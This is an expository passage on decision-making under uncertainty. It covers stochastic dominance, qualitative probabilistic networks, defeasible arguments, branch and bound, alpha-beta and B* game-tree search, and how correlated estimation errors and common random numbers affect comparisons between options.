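If option A dominates option B, A does at least as well as B in every state, meaning every way the uncertain facts might turn out. Multiplying each of these inequalities by the probability of its state and adding them up shows that A's expected utility is at least B's. This is true for any probabilities, so the agent doesn't need to know them.

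The argument assumes that the choice does not change the probabilities of the states. Suppose a driver reasons that he will either crash or not, and that driving fast saves time in both cases. If fast driving is worth 10 without a crash and −100 with one, and slow driving is worth 9 without a crash and −101 with one, fast driving is better in both states. But if the chance of a crash is 0.05 at high speed and 0.01 at low speed, the expected value is 4.5 for fast driving and 7.9 for slow driving.

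State-by-state dominance is a demanding condition. Suppose option A gives a utility of 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, while option B gives 3 on heads and 1 on tails. B is better on heads, so A does not dominate it. But heads and tails are equally likely, so swapping B's utilities, to give 1 on heads and 3 on tails, leaves its expected utility unchanged. A is better than this swapped version on both heads and tails, so A has a higher expected utility than B.

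The general form of this argument is first-order stochastic dominance. A stochastically dominates B if, for every x, A is no more likely than B to give the agent x or less.

To see why this settles the comparison, let u be a smooth utility function that increases with the payoff, u′ its slope, and h the highest payoff either option can give. The utility of a payoff y is u(h) minus everything that u gains between y and h. The gain at a point x counts in this subtraction only when the payoff is at or below x, which under A has probability F_A(x). Averaging over A's payoffs therefore gives

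E[u(A)] = u(h) − ∫ F_A(x) u′(x) dx,

and the same formula holds for B. Subtracting one from the other cancels u(h) and leaves

E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] = ∫ [F_B(x) − F_A(x)] u′(x) dx.

If A stochastically dominates B, the bracket is never negative. Since u is increasing, u′ is never negative, so the integral is at least zero. In the coin example, the bracket is 1/2 for x between 1 and 2, zero between 2 and 3, and 1/2 between 3 and 4. The difference in expected utility is therefore ½[u(2) − u(1)] + ½[u(4) − u(3)], which is positive for every utility function that assigns more utility to larger payoffs.

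An agent can therefore use stochastic dominance when it knows how it ranks the outcomes but has not worked out how much it values each. It still needs to know something about the probabilities, though sometimes only that certain cases are equally likely. Conversely, if A has at least as high an expected utility as B for *every* increasing utility function, then A stochastically dominates B.

Dominance is only a partial order, which means that it ranks some pairs of options but leaves many others unranked. For example, neither a sure payment of 4 nor an even chance of 0 or 10 dominates the other. The gamble is more likely to pay less than 4, but only the gamble can pay more than 4. The gamble is worth more than the sure payment if utility equals the payoff (5 against 4), but less if utility is the square root of the payoff (about 1.58 against 2).

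### Reasoning with signs

In a large problem, even checking whether one option dominates another might take a long calculation. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Michael Wellman developed a way to do it with very little arithmetic, using qualitative probabilistic networks. These have the same graph as a Bayesian network, but each arrow has a sign instead of a table of probabilities. For yes-or-no variables, a plus on the arrow from a to b means that b is at least as likely when a is true as when a is false, whatever the values of b's other parents. A minus means that b is at most as likely, a 0 means that a has no direct effect on b, and a question mark means that the direction of the effect is unknown or varies.

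For variables with more than two values, a plus means that the distribution of b given a higher value of a stochastically dominates the distribution given a lower value. Wellman's doctoral thesis, *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (1988), defends this definition partly because it doesn't depend on the scale of measurement. If more calcium in the blood tends to raise some quantity, the sign should be the same whether a doctor records the calcium level or its logarithm.

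The agent combines signs along a path by multiplying them. Suppose a affects c only through b. Then

P(c | a) − P(c | not a) = [P(b | a) − P(b | not a)] × [P(c | b) − P(c | not b)].

If both arrows are positive, neither bracket is negative, so a has a positive influence on c. The influence is negative if one arrow is negative, and positive if both are. When several paths lead from a to c, the agent adds their signs. Matching signs add to the same sign, but a plus and a minus add to a question mark, because the sign of the total effect depends on which effect is larger.

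In the earlier example, a delivery was late if storms had stopped the ferry or flooded the road. Suppose the agent can send the goods in January, when storms are more common, or in June. A storm makes both a stopped ferry and a flooded road more likely. Either problem makes a late delivery more likely, whether or not the other has occurred, and lateness lowers utility. The path from "January" to utility through the ferry therefore has three pluses and a minus, which multiply to a minus. The path through the road has the same signs. Both paths are negative, so their sum is negative and June is better.

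The two paths split at the storm and meet again at the delivery. An agent got a wrong probability from this kind of loop when it multiplied stored numbers as if they were independent. The loop doesn't cause an error here, because both effects go in the same direction however closely they are related.

Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, gave a method for passing signs from neighbour to neighbour that runs in polynomial time even in networks with loops. Every variable starts at 0 and can change once to a plus, a minus or a question mark. A plus or minus can later change to a question mark, which is final. As *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) points out, the procedure therefore visits each variable at most twice. Exact inference on the same graph may be NP-hard, but the sign method can be fast because it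 returns a question mark when it cannot determine a sign.

Now suppose freight is cheaper in January. This adds an arrow marked plus from "January" directly to utility. The agent adds this plus to the minus it found before and gets a question mark, so the signs alone no longer show which month is better.

Much early work on these networks also let signs pass backwards along an arrow, from an effect to its cause. Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, showed that this can give wrong answers when variables have more than two values. In one example, a temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and a probe normally measures it exactly but is occasionally faulty and shows a random value between 5 and 10. A higher temperature makes higher readings more likely, so the arrow from temperature to reading is positive. But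 a reading of 4.5 can only come from a working probe, so the temperature must be 4.5. A reading of 6 might come from a faulty probe, which leaves a small chance that the temperature is below 4. The temperature distribution given a reading of 6 therefore does not stochastically dominate the distribution given a reading of 4.5.

The mistake affected all the general inference methods that Carter knew of, but not networks in which every variable has only two values. An agent that only traces the effects of its decision forwards is also unaffected, because it doesn't need the backward step. The danger is greatest for an agent that observes something, reasons back to its cause, and then chooses an action based on that conclusion.

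### Discarding whole classes of plans

Wellman wanted planning programs to recognise senseless plans without scoring them. Wellman's *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2013), an early paper that appeared online only much later, works through a small medical example. A patient may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects. A test is positive more often for people with the disease, but it carries some risk. The doctor can test or not, and can treat never, always, only after a positive result or only after a negative result. This gives eight strategies, but two make no sense because they depend on the result of a test that nobody performs.

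Testing a patient and then never treating them is worse than doing nothing. The patient is equally likely to be ill under both strategies, and the only difference, whether the patient is ill or healthy, is the risk from the test. This is true however common the disease is. By the same argument, testing and then always treating is worse than treating without a test.

Treating only after a negative result is harder to rule out, because no single one of the other strategies always beats it. It can even be better than treating only after a positive result, if the test misses most cases and the treatment has few side effects. Wellman compares it with skipping the test and treating whenever a biased coin lands heads. Suppose the test is negative for 20 percent of ill people and 90 percent of healthy people, so those are the percentages treated after a negative result. If the coin has a 20 percent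 chance of landing heads, the doctor who uses it treats 20 percent of each group. Just as many ill people benefit, fewer healthy people suffer side effects, and nobody undergoes the test.

The coin strategy is therefore better. Its expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of treating everyone and treating no one, so at least one of these two strategies must be at least as good as the coin. The doctor can discard treatment after a negative result without knowing which one. The percentages don't matter either, as long as the test is negative at least as often for healthy people as for ill ones. The doctor does need numbers to choose among the three remaining strategies, which are doing nothing, treating without a test, and testing and treating after a positive result.

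Wellman built this approach into a program called SUDO-PLANNER, which compares classes of plans instead of single plans. One class dominates another if, for every plan in the second, some plan in the first is at least as good. A program can prove this without finding the better plan in each case. If a class dominates a larger class that contains it, the planner can search only the smaller one.

His main example is a patient with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that may burst. Surgeons can repair it, but the patient also has disease in the coronary arteries and the arteries that supply the brain, so the operation might cause a heart attack or a stroke. SUDO-PLANNER handles such cases with an additional kind of sign for how two variables interact. For instance, surgery does more to prevent a rupture when the aneurysm is large. From this and other interactions, the program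 inferred that the best policy is to operate if and only if the aneurysm is above some size, but it could not determine that size.

If a policy is to operate at one size but not at a larger one, it can be changed without making it worse. If operating at the smaller size does no good, doctors can stop operating at that size. If it does good, operating at the larger size does at least as much good, so they can operate at that size too. So for any policy, some policy with a single threshold is at least as good. If doctors distinguish ten sizes, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to decide at which sizes to operate, but only 11 of them have a single threshold. The planner can discard the other 1,013 without computing the expected utility of any.

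An interaction between a decision and another variable can be informative even when the sign of the decision's overall effect is ambiguous. Another example in the thesis is the heart drug digitalis. It slows a racing heart, but it also makes the heart muscle more likely to fire on its own, which can cause a fatal disturbance of the rhythm. Because these effects oppose each other, their signs don't determine whether a larger dose is better. But high calcium strengthens the dangerous effect. Given a further assumption about how heart rate and rhythm together affect the patient's utility, the best dose is lower for patients with more calcium. A planner can then rule out any policy that raises the dose as calcium rises, without knowing the best dose for any patient.

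SUDO-PLANNER took about two minutes on a workstation of the time to analyse the aneurysm case, and it reached all the conclusions Wellman had wanted. But the aneurysm case was the only complete example he ran. He reports that small changes to the program's medical knowledge could cause seemingly chaotic changes in the networks it built, and sometimes weaker or even invalid conclusions. He also had to supply five answers by hand where the signs conflicted.

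### Settling a trade-off with a few numbers

One of these conflicts involved coronary disease, which makes a heart attack during surgery more likely. That is a reason not to operate. But the disease also shortens life expectancy, so the patient has less to lose from the other risks of surgery, which is a reason in favour. Wellman considered the first effect much larger, but the network did not represent this, so the program's result was a question mark. Since a question mark combined with anything except 0 gives another question mark, this blocked every later conclusion that depended on the result.

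This is the main limitation of signs, and it affects most decisions that people find difficult. But an agent that reaches a question mark doesn't have to evaluate both options. SUDO-PLANNER passed each conflict to an outside source, which only had to return a plus or a minus, and then continued as if it had derived the sign itself. An agent can find the missing sign by calculating only the numbers needed to compare the two options.

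In the delivery example, suppose the cheaper freight in January is worth 5 and a late delivery costs 100. January is better if it raises the chance of a late delivery by less than 5 percentage points. The month affects the delivery only through storms, so this increase equals the increase in the chance of a storm multiplied by how much a storm raises the chance of being late. The second factor cannot exceed 1. If the agent knows that storms are at most 4 percentage points more likely in January, then the extra expected loss from lateness is at most 4, and the agent can conclude that January is better without using any numbers about the ferry or the road.

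If storms are 10 percentage points more likely in January, this bound allows a loss of up to 10, which is too large to show that January is better. The agent could then work out the chance of a late delivery during a storm. With the earlier probabilities, this is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.475. A storm cannot raise the chance of a late delivery by more than this, so the loss is at most 100 × 0.10 × 0.475 = 4.75, and January is still better.

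If storms are 12 points more likely in January, the bound rises to 5.7, and the agent also needs to know the chance of a late delivery without a storm. That chance is 0.0775, so a storm raises it by 0.3975 and the loss is 4.77. January is again better. The agent still hasn't evaluated either option, because it knows only how much more common storms are in January, not how common they are in either month.

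*Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) presents two systematic versions of this idea. In the first, a program uses numbers to eliminate variables from the ambiguous part of the network, one at a time, until the sign is clear. In the second, it computes bounds from a simplified network whose variables have fewer values, and adds detail until the bounds determine the sign. Both assume that all the numbers are available, so they save computing time but not the work of collecting data. When two options are almost equal, the program may have to use nearly all the numbers.

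### Arguments that stand until a better one defeats them

The comparisons so far have been proofs, so no further thought can reverse them if their assumptions are true. An agent that has run out of time may have to settle for less than a proof. *Defeasible Decisions* (Loui, 2013, written around 1990) treats each analysis of a decision as a defeasible argument, one that justifies a choice for now but that a better argument may later overturn.

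He illustrates this with a traveller at an airport who could rent an Alfa or an economy car. There is a 0.4 chance that the traveller's department will reimburse him for the Alfa. Considering only the cost and the pleasure of driving, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected value is therefore 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4, compared with 2 for the economy car, which is an argument for the Alfa. Then he remembers that the head of his department will be annoyed, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4. The Alfa's expected value is now only 0.8, which is an argument for the economy car. The second argument defeats the first because it includes everything in the first and also the department head's annoyance.

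Unlike the firm that cancelled p, the traveller assigns a number to each option, but he computes it from a few features of the outcome and doesn't claim that it is the option's true expected utility. Loui adds up the contributions of separate features unless the agent knows of an exception. For example, if smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, the agent might know that the two together contribute −60 instead of −70.

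A defeated argument can also be reinstated. Suppose a first argument favours option a over b because a is worth 3 and b is worth 1. A second argument values a third option, c, at 5 and so counts against a. A third argument uses another feature of c to lower its value to 2. This defeats the second argument, and a is the best choice again, although the agent has learned nothing new about a or b. If two arguments conflict and neither uses all the information in the other, neither defeats the other. This happens if the traveller knows only that driving an Alfa is desirable and that a big expense is undesirable, and has not yet considered the two together.

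The weakness of this method is that the choice can depend on which considerations come to mind before time runs out. Suppose the Alfa would impress the traveller's friends, which adds 2 to its value whether or not the department pays. Its expected value rises from 0.8 to 2.8, and it again beats the economy car. The traveller would take the economy car if he had to decide just before thinking of his friends, but a minute later he would take the Alfa. Loui accepts that more deliberation can reverse a decision, and acknowledges that the proposal is incomplete and lacks a developed account of how an agent should control its search for arguments.

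## How can an agent find the best of many options while examining only some of them?

An agent with 1,000 options needs 999 pairwise comparisons to find the best one. It compares the first two, keeps the winner, compares that with the third, and so on. No other way of comparing pairs needs fewer, because every option except the best has to lose at least once and each comparison has only one loser. An agent that evaluates every option needs 1,000 evaluations, and then picking the largest number takes almost no time. Comparing therefore barely reduces the number of steps. It saves time only if a comparison takes much less time than an evaluation, or if the agent can rule out many options with one argument.

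The agent can also need many more than 999 comparisons, because arguments from dominance or from signs leave many pairs unranked. When the agent cannot rank the current winner against the next option, it has to keep both and test later options against each. If it could not rank any pair, it would try all 499,500 pairs without eliminating any option.

### Numbers that can be used again

Evaluating options also gives the agent values it can reuse. If the best option becomes unavailable, an agent with 1,000 stored values can immediately identify the second best. An agent that only made comparisons may have to start again, since the other 999 options might all have lost to the winner without being compared with each other. A knockout tournament reduces this extra work. With 1,000 options, the winner plays at most ten matches, and the runner-up must be one of the options the winner beat, so nine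 more comparisons are enough to find it. But if the price of an option rises by 2, the agent with stored values just subtracts 2 from that option's value, while the other agent has to check whether the reasons behind its earlier comparisons still hold.

Manfred stored numbers because they combine many independent pieces of information. Suppose an engineer thinks a pump is as likely to be faulty as sound, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 1. She runs three independent tests, and each gives a result that is twice as likely from a faulty pump as from a sound one. The odds become 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, and she can forget the individual tests and remember only the final odds.

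The commenter replied that pieces of information are very rarely independent. If the second and third tests read the same sensor and so always agree, the third adds nothing and the odds are 4 to 1. The commenter therefore considers a probability to be a list, because the agent also has to store how it depends on other variables.

Manfred is right when the evidence comes from separate sources and the agent will use the result in many decisions, since it only has to do the calculation once. The commenter's advice suits an agent that faces a single choice and whose evidence has shared causes. Those causes make an accurate probability hard to compute, but they may cancel when the agent compares options, as the ferry did for the traveller. As a compromise, the agent can compute a bound on the probability, which it can also store and reuse, and which usually takes less computation than an exact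 value.

### Discarding groups of options

Suppose a firm planning a factory can choose among ten sites, ten suppliers and ten opening dates, which makes 1,000 plans. It evaluates one promising plan at the first site and finds that the plan is worth 60. At the second site, the rent is so high that even the best supplier and date could not make a plan worth more than 55. Because this upper bound is below 60, the firm can reject all 100 plans at the second site without evaluating any of them.

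The general method is branch and bound. The agent divides its options into groups, computes an upper bound for each group, and discards every group whose upper bound is below the best lower bound it has found for any option. It then splits the remaining groups and repeats. If the firm eliminates seven of the ten sites this way, it next computes a bound for each of the 30 combinations of a remaining site and a supplier. If it then eliminates 26 of those combinations, it has 40 plans left to evaluate, for a total of 10 + 30 + 40 = 80 calculations instead of 1,000.

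An agent can often find an upper bound for a group by ignoring a constraint. The firm might assume that its cheapest supplier delivers to every site. That plan may not exist, but no real plan can beat it. Ignoring more constraints makes the bound faster to calculate but looser. If the bounds are so loose that they eliminate nothing, the firm does 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 calculations, more than it would need to evaluate every plan directly.

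Wellman's planning program also discarded whole classes of plans, using only the sign of each influence, positive or negative. Branch and bound needs numbers, but it can continue when the signs conflict.

### Refuting a move without learning its value

In a game such as chess, the value of a move depends on the opponent's reply. A simple chess program looks a fixed number of turns ahead, gives each position it reaches a score, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score for the program. A move is then worth the lowest score among its replies. Here is a small example with three moves and three replies to each:

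| Move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth 5. The first reply to B scores 3, so B is worth at most 3 and the program drops it, without finding out that B is worth only 2. The first reply to C scores 8, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores 4, so the program drops C as well. It chooses A after scoring six of the nine positions. The Chessprogramming Wiki says that one refutation is enough to avoid a move, so there is no need to look for a stronger one.

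Alpha-beta search applies this idea at every turn of a longer game. The program keeps two numbers: alpha, the score it is already sure of getting, and beta, the score the opponent can already limit it to. It abandons, or prunes, a line of play as soon as it can tell from these numbers that one of the players would avoid it. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* page quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, as saying that people prune in this way when they play, but that early chess programmers, including Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, did not notice this.

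In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out how much the method can save. If each player has b moves at every turn and the program looks d turns ahead, there are b^d final positions, or leaves. For even d, the program has to score at least

b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1

of them. With b = 10 and d = 4, this is 100 + 100 − 1 = 199 leaves out of 10,000.

The formula comes from two proofs the program has to complete. Let v be the score when both sides play their best. To show that it can get at least v, the program needs only one good move at each of its own turns, but it has to consider all b replies at each of the opponent's d/2 turns. This takes b^(d/2) leaves. To show that it can't get more than v, it has to consider all its own moves but only one good reply to each, which takes another b^(d/2) leaves. The two proofs share only the leaf that best play leads to.

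The program reaches this minimum only if it tries the best moves first. In the table, the minimum is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, but the program scored six positions because its first attempt to refute C failed. If it had examined B first, then C, then A, it would have scored all nine. An agent therefore benefits from a rough guess about which options are good, even when it doesn't trust the guess enough to act on it.

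Most decisions involve chance, with or without an opponent. Ballard (1983) extended these cutoffs to games with random events, such as the dice rolls in backgammon, where a position's value is an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a roll has three equally likely results and every score lies between 0 and 10. If the first two results score 1 each, the average is at most (1 + 1 + 10)/3 = 4. A program that already has a move worth 5 can skip evaluating the third result.

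### Stopping when one move is proved best

Alpha-beta search doesn't compute the exact values of most bad moves, but it computes the exact value of the best one. An agent that only has to choose a move doesn't need that value either. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and a former world champion of correspondence chess, designed a search called B* that doesn't require it. He described B* in a report, _The B* Tree Search Algorithm_ (Berliner, 1978), and in a journal article the following year.

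Berliner began by considering positions with only one sensible move. An alpha-beta program still searches to its full depth to refute all the other moves. A program that always follows the most promising line may keep searching the one good move indefinitely. A human master usually sees quickly that nothing else is worth playing, and makes the move.

B* gives every position an optimistic value and a pessimistic value, which serve as upper and lower bounds. Looking further ahead tends to bring the two together. The search ends when the pessimistic value of one move is at least as high as the optimistic value of every other. Suppose the program has three moves with these bounds:

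- A is worth between 5 and 9.
- B is worth between 3 and 7.
- C is worth between 1 and 4.

The program has already ruled out C, since C can't be worth more than 4 and A is worth at least 5. It can separate A from B either by raising A's lower bound to 7, a strategy Berliner called "prove best", or by cutting B's upper bound to 5, which he called "disprove the rest".

After move A it is the opponent's turn, so A's lower bound is the lowest of the lower bounds of the replies. To raise that bound to 7, the program has to show that *every* reply leaves it with at least 7. To cut B's upper bound to 5, it needs to find only *one* reply to B that leaves it with at most 5. Suppose it looks at three replies to B and finds that they leave it with between 4 and 7, between 3 and 5, and between 6 and 7. The opponent can choose the second, so B is now worth between 3 and 5. A is worth between 5 and 9,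 so the program can stop searching and play A without knowing its exact value.

If B had been one of six rivals with an upper bound of 7, the program would have had to refute all six, and raising A's lower bound instead might have been quicker. The program can also combine the two methods. If it raises A's lower bound to 6 and cuts B's upper bound to 6, the proof is complete. In each case, it stops exploring a line of play as soon as the bound is good enough for the proof.

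No simple rule always picks the proof that takes less computation. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that a related problem, deciding which option to examine first when time is limited, is NP-hard even if the agent can examine each option in a single step.

Berliner believed that chess masters search in much the same way. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had recorded masters thinking aloud and described how they try to show that a move is better than its nearest competitor. Berliner thought de Groot came very close to discovering the algorithm.

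### Tests on artificial games

Berliner tested B* on 1,600 computer-generated game trees with 3 to 10 moves at each turn. The generator gave every position valid bounds. He compared several versions of B* with a best-first search that used the same bounds and stopping rule but could only try to prove the leading move best. He counted a search as a failure if it went more than 100 turns deep or stored more than 30,000 positions.

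The best-performing version of B* considered all the alternatives before choosing a strategy, gave priority to parts of the tree it had not yet searched deeply, and aimed for the midpoint between the two bounds. It visited 32 percent as many positions as the best-first search on trees where that search finished after visiting more than 1,000, and 47 percent as many where that search visited between 200 and 1,000. Failures fell from 226 to 71. Most of the gain therefore came from being able to disprove the rivals, and the gain was largest on the hardest trees.

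Berliner also let an alpha-beta search use the bounds. It typically visited three to seven times as many positions as the best-first search. The alpha-beta search solved no problem that required looking more than 19 turns ahead, while the best version of B* solved some at a depth of 94.

These results show how much work B* can avoid when it has good bounds, but good bounds can be hard to get. Berliner tried B* on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 frame into a given order, using as few moves as possible. He easily found good lower bounds on the number of moves by working out how far each tile would have to travel if nothing were in its way. But a useful upper bound requires something close to a solution, and his best method gave one only for positions within about eight moves of the solution. B* easily solved puzzles of about 12 moves, but the hardest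 ones take 30. He expected fewer difficulties in two-player games, because one side's optimistic value is the other side's pessimistic value.

### Bounds that may be wrong

A proof by B* is reliable only if its bounds are correct. If B's true value is 8 but the program's upper bound for B is 5, the program will play A and stop, however much time it has left. In chess the bounds come from rules of thumb, which can miss a threat two moves away.

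Berliner tried to measure how much invalid bounds matter by introducing some deliberately. At 5 percent of positions, he let the values after the next move spread over a range 50 percent wider than the bounds allowed. He reported that the search took 5 to 10 percent more effort and did not consider this serious. But a wrong bound can also lead the program to choose a worse move, which matters more than the extra effort, and his figures do not show how often this happened. He also argued that every program that looks only part of the way ahead relies on estimates, and he saw no reason why errors in bounds should do more harm than errors in single scores.

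Berliner and McConnell (1994) report in _B* Probability Based Search_ that they and others had tried B* on a variety of games without great success. The bounds of the two best moves rarely separated completely, and errors in the bounds sometimes kept the program from ever examining an important move.

Valid bounds can also fail to show which of two positions is better. Suppose the program can reach either of two positions, and will choose the next move in both. In the first, it will have three moves, each worth between 0 and 99. In the second, it will have one move worth between 0 and 99, one between −20 and 40, and one between −40 and 15. Since the program can pick its best move, both positions have a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 99. Yet the first is clearly better, because it has three moves that could be worth more than 40, and the second has only one. If every value in a range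 is equally likely and the moves are independent, the chance of getting more than 50 is about 87 percent in the first position and just under 50 percent in the second.

### Distributions in place of bounds

Andrew Palay, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, dealt with this in the early 1980s by replacing each pair of bounds with a probability distribution. Berliner and McConnell later built a simplified version into Hitech, a chess machine with special hardware. For each move, the program runs a short alpha-beta search to get a realistic value. To get an optimistic value, it runs another search in which one side gets an extra move, which reveals threats. It then treats every value between the two as equally likely. If the realistic value is 20 and the optimistic value is 250, the chance of reaching at least 150 is 100/230, or about 43 percent.

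The search has two phases. In the first, the program looks for the move with the best prospects. It sets a target halfway between the realistic value of the leading move and the optimistic value of its closest rival, and concentrates on lines with a good chance of reaching that target. In the second, it searches for an opponent's reply that refutes the selected move. The reply only has to be good enough to make some other move the better choice, even if it isn't the opponent's best. If the program finds one, it returns to the first phase. It stops when no other move is likely to catch up, or when it reaches a limit on effort.

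The commenter's objection about independence applies again when the program works with probabilities. If the opponent has five replies, the program reaches its target only if all five allow it. If each has an 80 percent chance of allowing it and the chances are independent, the combined chance is about 33 percent. But if the program can answer all five replies with the same strong move, that move works against all of them or none, and the true chance may be close to 80 percent. Berliner and McConnell had the program treat replies with the same best answer as a single group. Their only justification was that the program played better this way.

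Berliner and McConnell tested the new B* version of Hitech against the older alpha-beta version in 24 games, starting from 12 positions with each program playing both sides. The new version lost 14 to 10, and it had to hand over to the old one in endgames, which it played badly. It also scored slightly lower on a book of chess problems at normal speed. In the middle game, doubling the new version's time raised its score by 9 percent, while quadrupling the old version's time raised its score by 5 percent. Extra time didn't help the new version in the openings. Berliner and McConnell concluded that B* would benefit more than alpha-beta from faster computers, but their evidence comes mainly from the middle game.

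Michael Buro used probabilities in a more limited way in Logistello, a program that beat the human world champion at the board game Othello 6–0 in 1997. His method, ProbCut, keeps the alpha-beta framework but also discards moves that are only *probably* irrelevant. It relies on the correlation between the scores that shallow and deep searches give the same position. For example, the program may already have a move worth 5 when a shallow search scores another at 2. If deep scores typically differ from shallow ones by about 1, the program can skip the deep search of the second move at a small risk of error. The programmer chooses how large a risk to accept.

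Baum and Smith (1997), in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing*, depart further from the standard approach. They argue that looking ahead is meant to guard against errors in the program's scores, yet alpha-beta treats the scores at the end of the search as exact. Their program instead models its own uncertainty about each position, and uses that model to choose a move and to decide which lines to examine further.

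When scores are uncertain, the rule for combining them also has to change. Suppose a player will later choose between two moves, each with an independent 50 percent chance of winning. The player will win half the time if they still can't tell the moves apart by then, but 75 percent of the time if they have learned which moves win, because they will lose only if both are bad. Baum, in *On Optimal Game Tree Propagation for Imperfect Players*, concluded that ordinary minimax, which would give 50 percent here, is approximately correct for turns close to the present. A rule closer to the 75 percent calculation is better for distant turns, because the player will have studied them much more closely by the time they arrive. In experiments with the board game Kalah, a formula that shifts from minimax toward the other rule as depth increases did better than either rule alone.

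## What goes wrong when two rough estimates are compared?

An agent that can't prove one option better than another can still estimate both and take the one with the higher estimate. The commenter in the discussion of the robot warned against this when the two estimates contain different errors, which they usually do if the agent stops calculating both sums partway through. Valid bounds on both sums avoid this problem, but often the agent has only a rough estimate for each option. How often it then picks the better one depends on the size of the errors, and even more on whether the two estimates share them.

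### The error in a difference

Let X be the agent's estimate of option A and Y its estimate of option B. If an estimate is right on average, its variance is the average of its squared error. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and roughly the size of a typical error. The agent's choice depends only on whether X − Y is positive, and

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y).

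The last term contains the covariance, which is the average product of the two errors. It is positive when the estimates tend to be too high or too low together, and zero when the errors are independent.

Suppose A is worth 2 more than B, and the error in each estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the difference between the estimates, X − Y, has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200 and a standard deviation of about 14, so the agent picks A about 56 percent of the time. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.99, their covariance is 0.99 × 10 × 10 = 99. The variance of the difference then falls to 200 − 198 = 2, and its standard deviation to about 1.4. The agent now picks A about 92 percent of the time, although each estimate is still typically off by five times the gap between the options.

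To do as well with independent errors, the agent would have to cut each standard deviation from 10 to 1, which takes 100 times as many samples if it estimates by sampling. But the correlation has to be very high, since at 0.9 the agent picks A only 67 percent of the time.

Independent errors make the comparison weak, but on these assumptions it still beats guessing. Comparing two incomplete sums, as in the commenter's example, can do worse, because the omitted terms rarely average zero. Suppose the agent runs out of time before subtracting costs totalling 12 from B's sum. On average X − Y is then 2 − 12 = −10, and with independent errors of the same size as before, the agent picks A only 24 percent of the time. Computing the rest more carefully makes this worse, and if the agent reduces both standard deviations to 1, it will almost never pick A. If it had left the same 12 out of both sums,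 the omissions would have cancelled. An agent that can't finish two sums should therefore try to stop at the same place in both.

### Common random numbers

When the agent estimates by simulation, it can create the correlation by testing both options on the same random draws. Statisticians call this common random numbers.

For example, a baker is choosing between baking 100 and 110 loaves each morning. A loaf costs 1 to make and sells for 3, unsold loaves are worth nothing, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 loaves. Baking 110 earns 166 a day on average, and baking 100 earns 162.5. The baker doesn't know these averages, so she estimates them by simulating 100 days for each plan. If she simulates different days for each plan, the difference between her estimates has a standard deviation of 7.7, more than twice the true gap of 3.5, and she picks the better plan about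 68 percent of the time. If she tests both plans on the same 100 days, the standard deviation falls to 1.4 and she picks the better plan about 99 percent of the time. She would need about 28 times as many days to get the same precision with separate days.

Both plans do badly on quiet days and well on busy ones. When the baker compares them on the same days, this effect cancels out of the difference in their earnings, so she can compare the plans more accurately, though her estimate of what either one earns is no better.

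Sharing the draws makes the comparison noisier when the same luck helps one option and hurts the other. Let R be the day's rainfall on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A stall can sell umbrellas and earn 20R, or sell ice cream and earn 21(1 − R). If each product is simulated on separate days, the difference in earnings has a variance of about 70 per day. If they share days, the covariance is negative and the variance doubles to about 140. The stallholder should instead simulate ice cream in the opposite weather, using 1 − R wherever the umbrella simulation uses R. Each product still gets every kind of weather equally often, so neither estimate becomes biased. Umbrellas now earn 20R and ice cream earns 21R, so ice cream earns more on every draw.

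The way a simulation draws its random numbers can also destroy the benefit. If it takes them all from one list, and one plan needs an extra number for a delivery, every later number shifts by one place. The number that sets Monday's demand under the first plan might then determine whether the oven fails on Tuesday under the second. The errors are no longer shared, and the agent may believe its comparison is much more precise than it is.

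Sharing can lead to worse choices even in the bakery if the baker simulates only one day. The extra ten loaves lose money when demand is below about 103, which happens on 53 percent of days, and they are worth baking only because they earn more on busy days than they lose on quiet ones. A single shared day therefore favors the better plan only 47 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for two separate days. Lower variance reliably leads to better choices when the errors are roughly symmetric, as they become once the baker averages over many days.

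### Comparing head to head

People who estimate by judgement have the same problem, and they can't fix it by reusing random numbers. Paul Christiano, a researcher in theoretical computer science and AI alignment, made this argument in *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, an April 2013 post on his blog *Rational Altruist*. In his example, Alice and Bob have a year to choose between two projects that both reduce carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much project X cuts emissions and how much good each unit of reduction does, then multiplies the two. Bob does the same for project Y. They trust each other, their estimates are right on average, and they choose the project with the higher product.

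Suppose X avoids 110 tonnes and Y avoids 100. Alice evaluates X and Bob evaluates Y, and both get the tonnes right, but Alice values a tonne at 4 and Bob values it at 5. X then scores 440 and Y scores 500, so they choose Y, although X avoids more of the same thing. If each of them is typically off by 20 percent about the value of a tonne, they choose the better project only about 63 percent of the time. They would be right every time if they compared only the tonnes. Christiano concludes that the analysis of one option should be as similar as possible to the analysis of the other.

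This example resembles the one about the traveller's ferry, where an unknown factor cancelled exactly. Christiano claims that something similar happens in less tidy cases, and he answers three objections to this claim.

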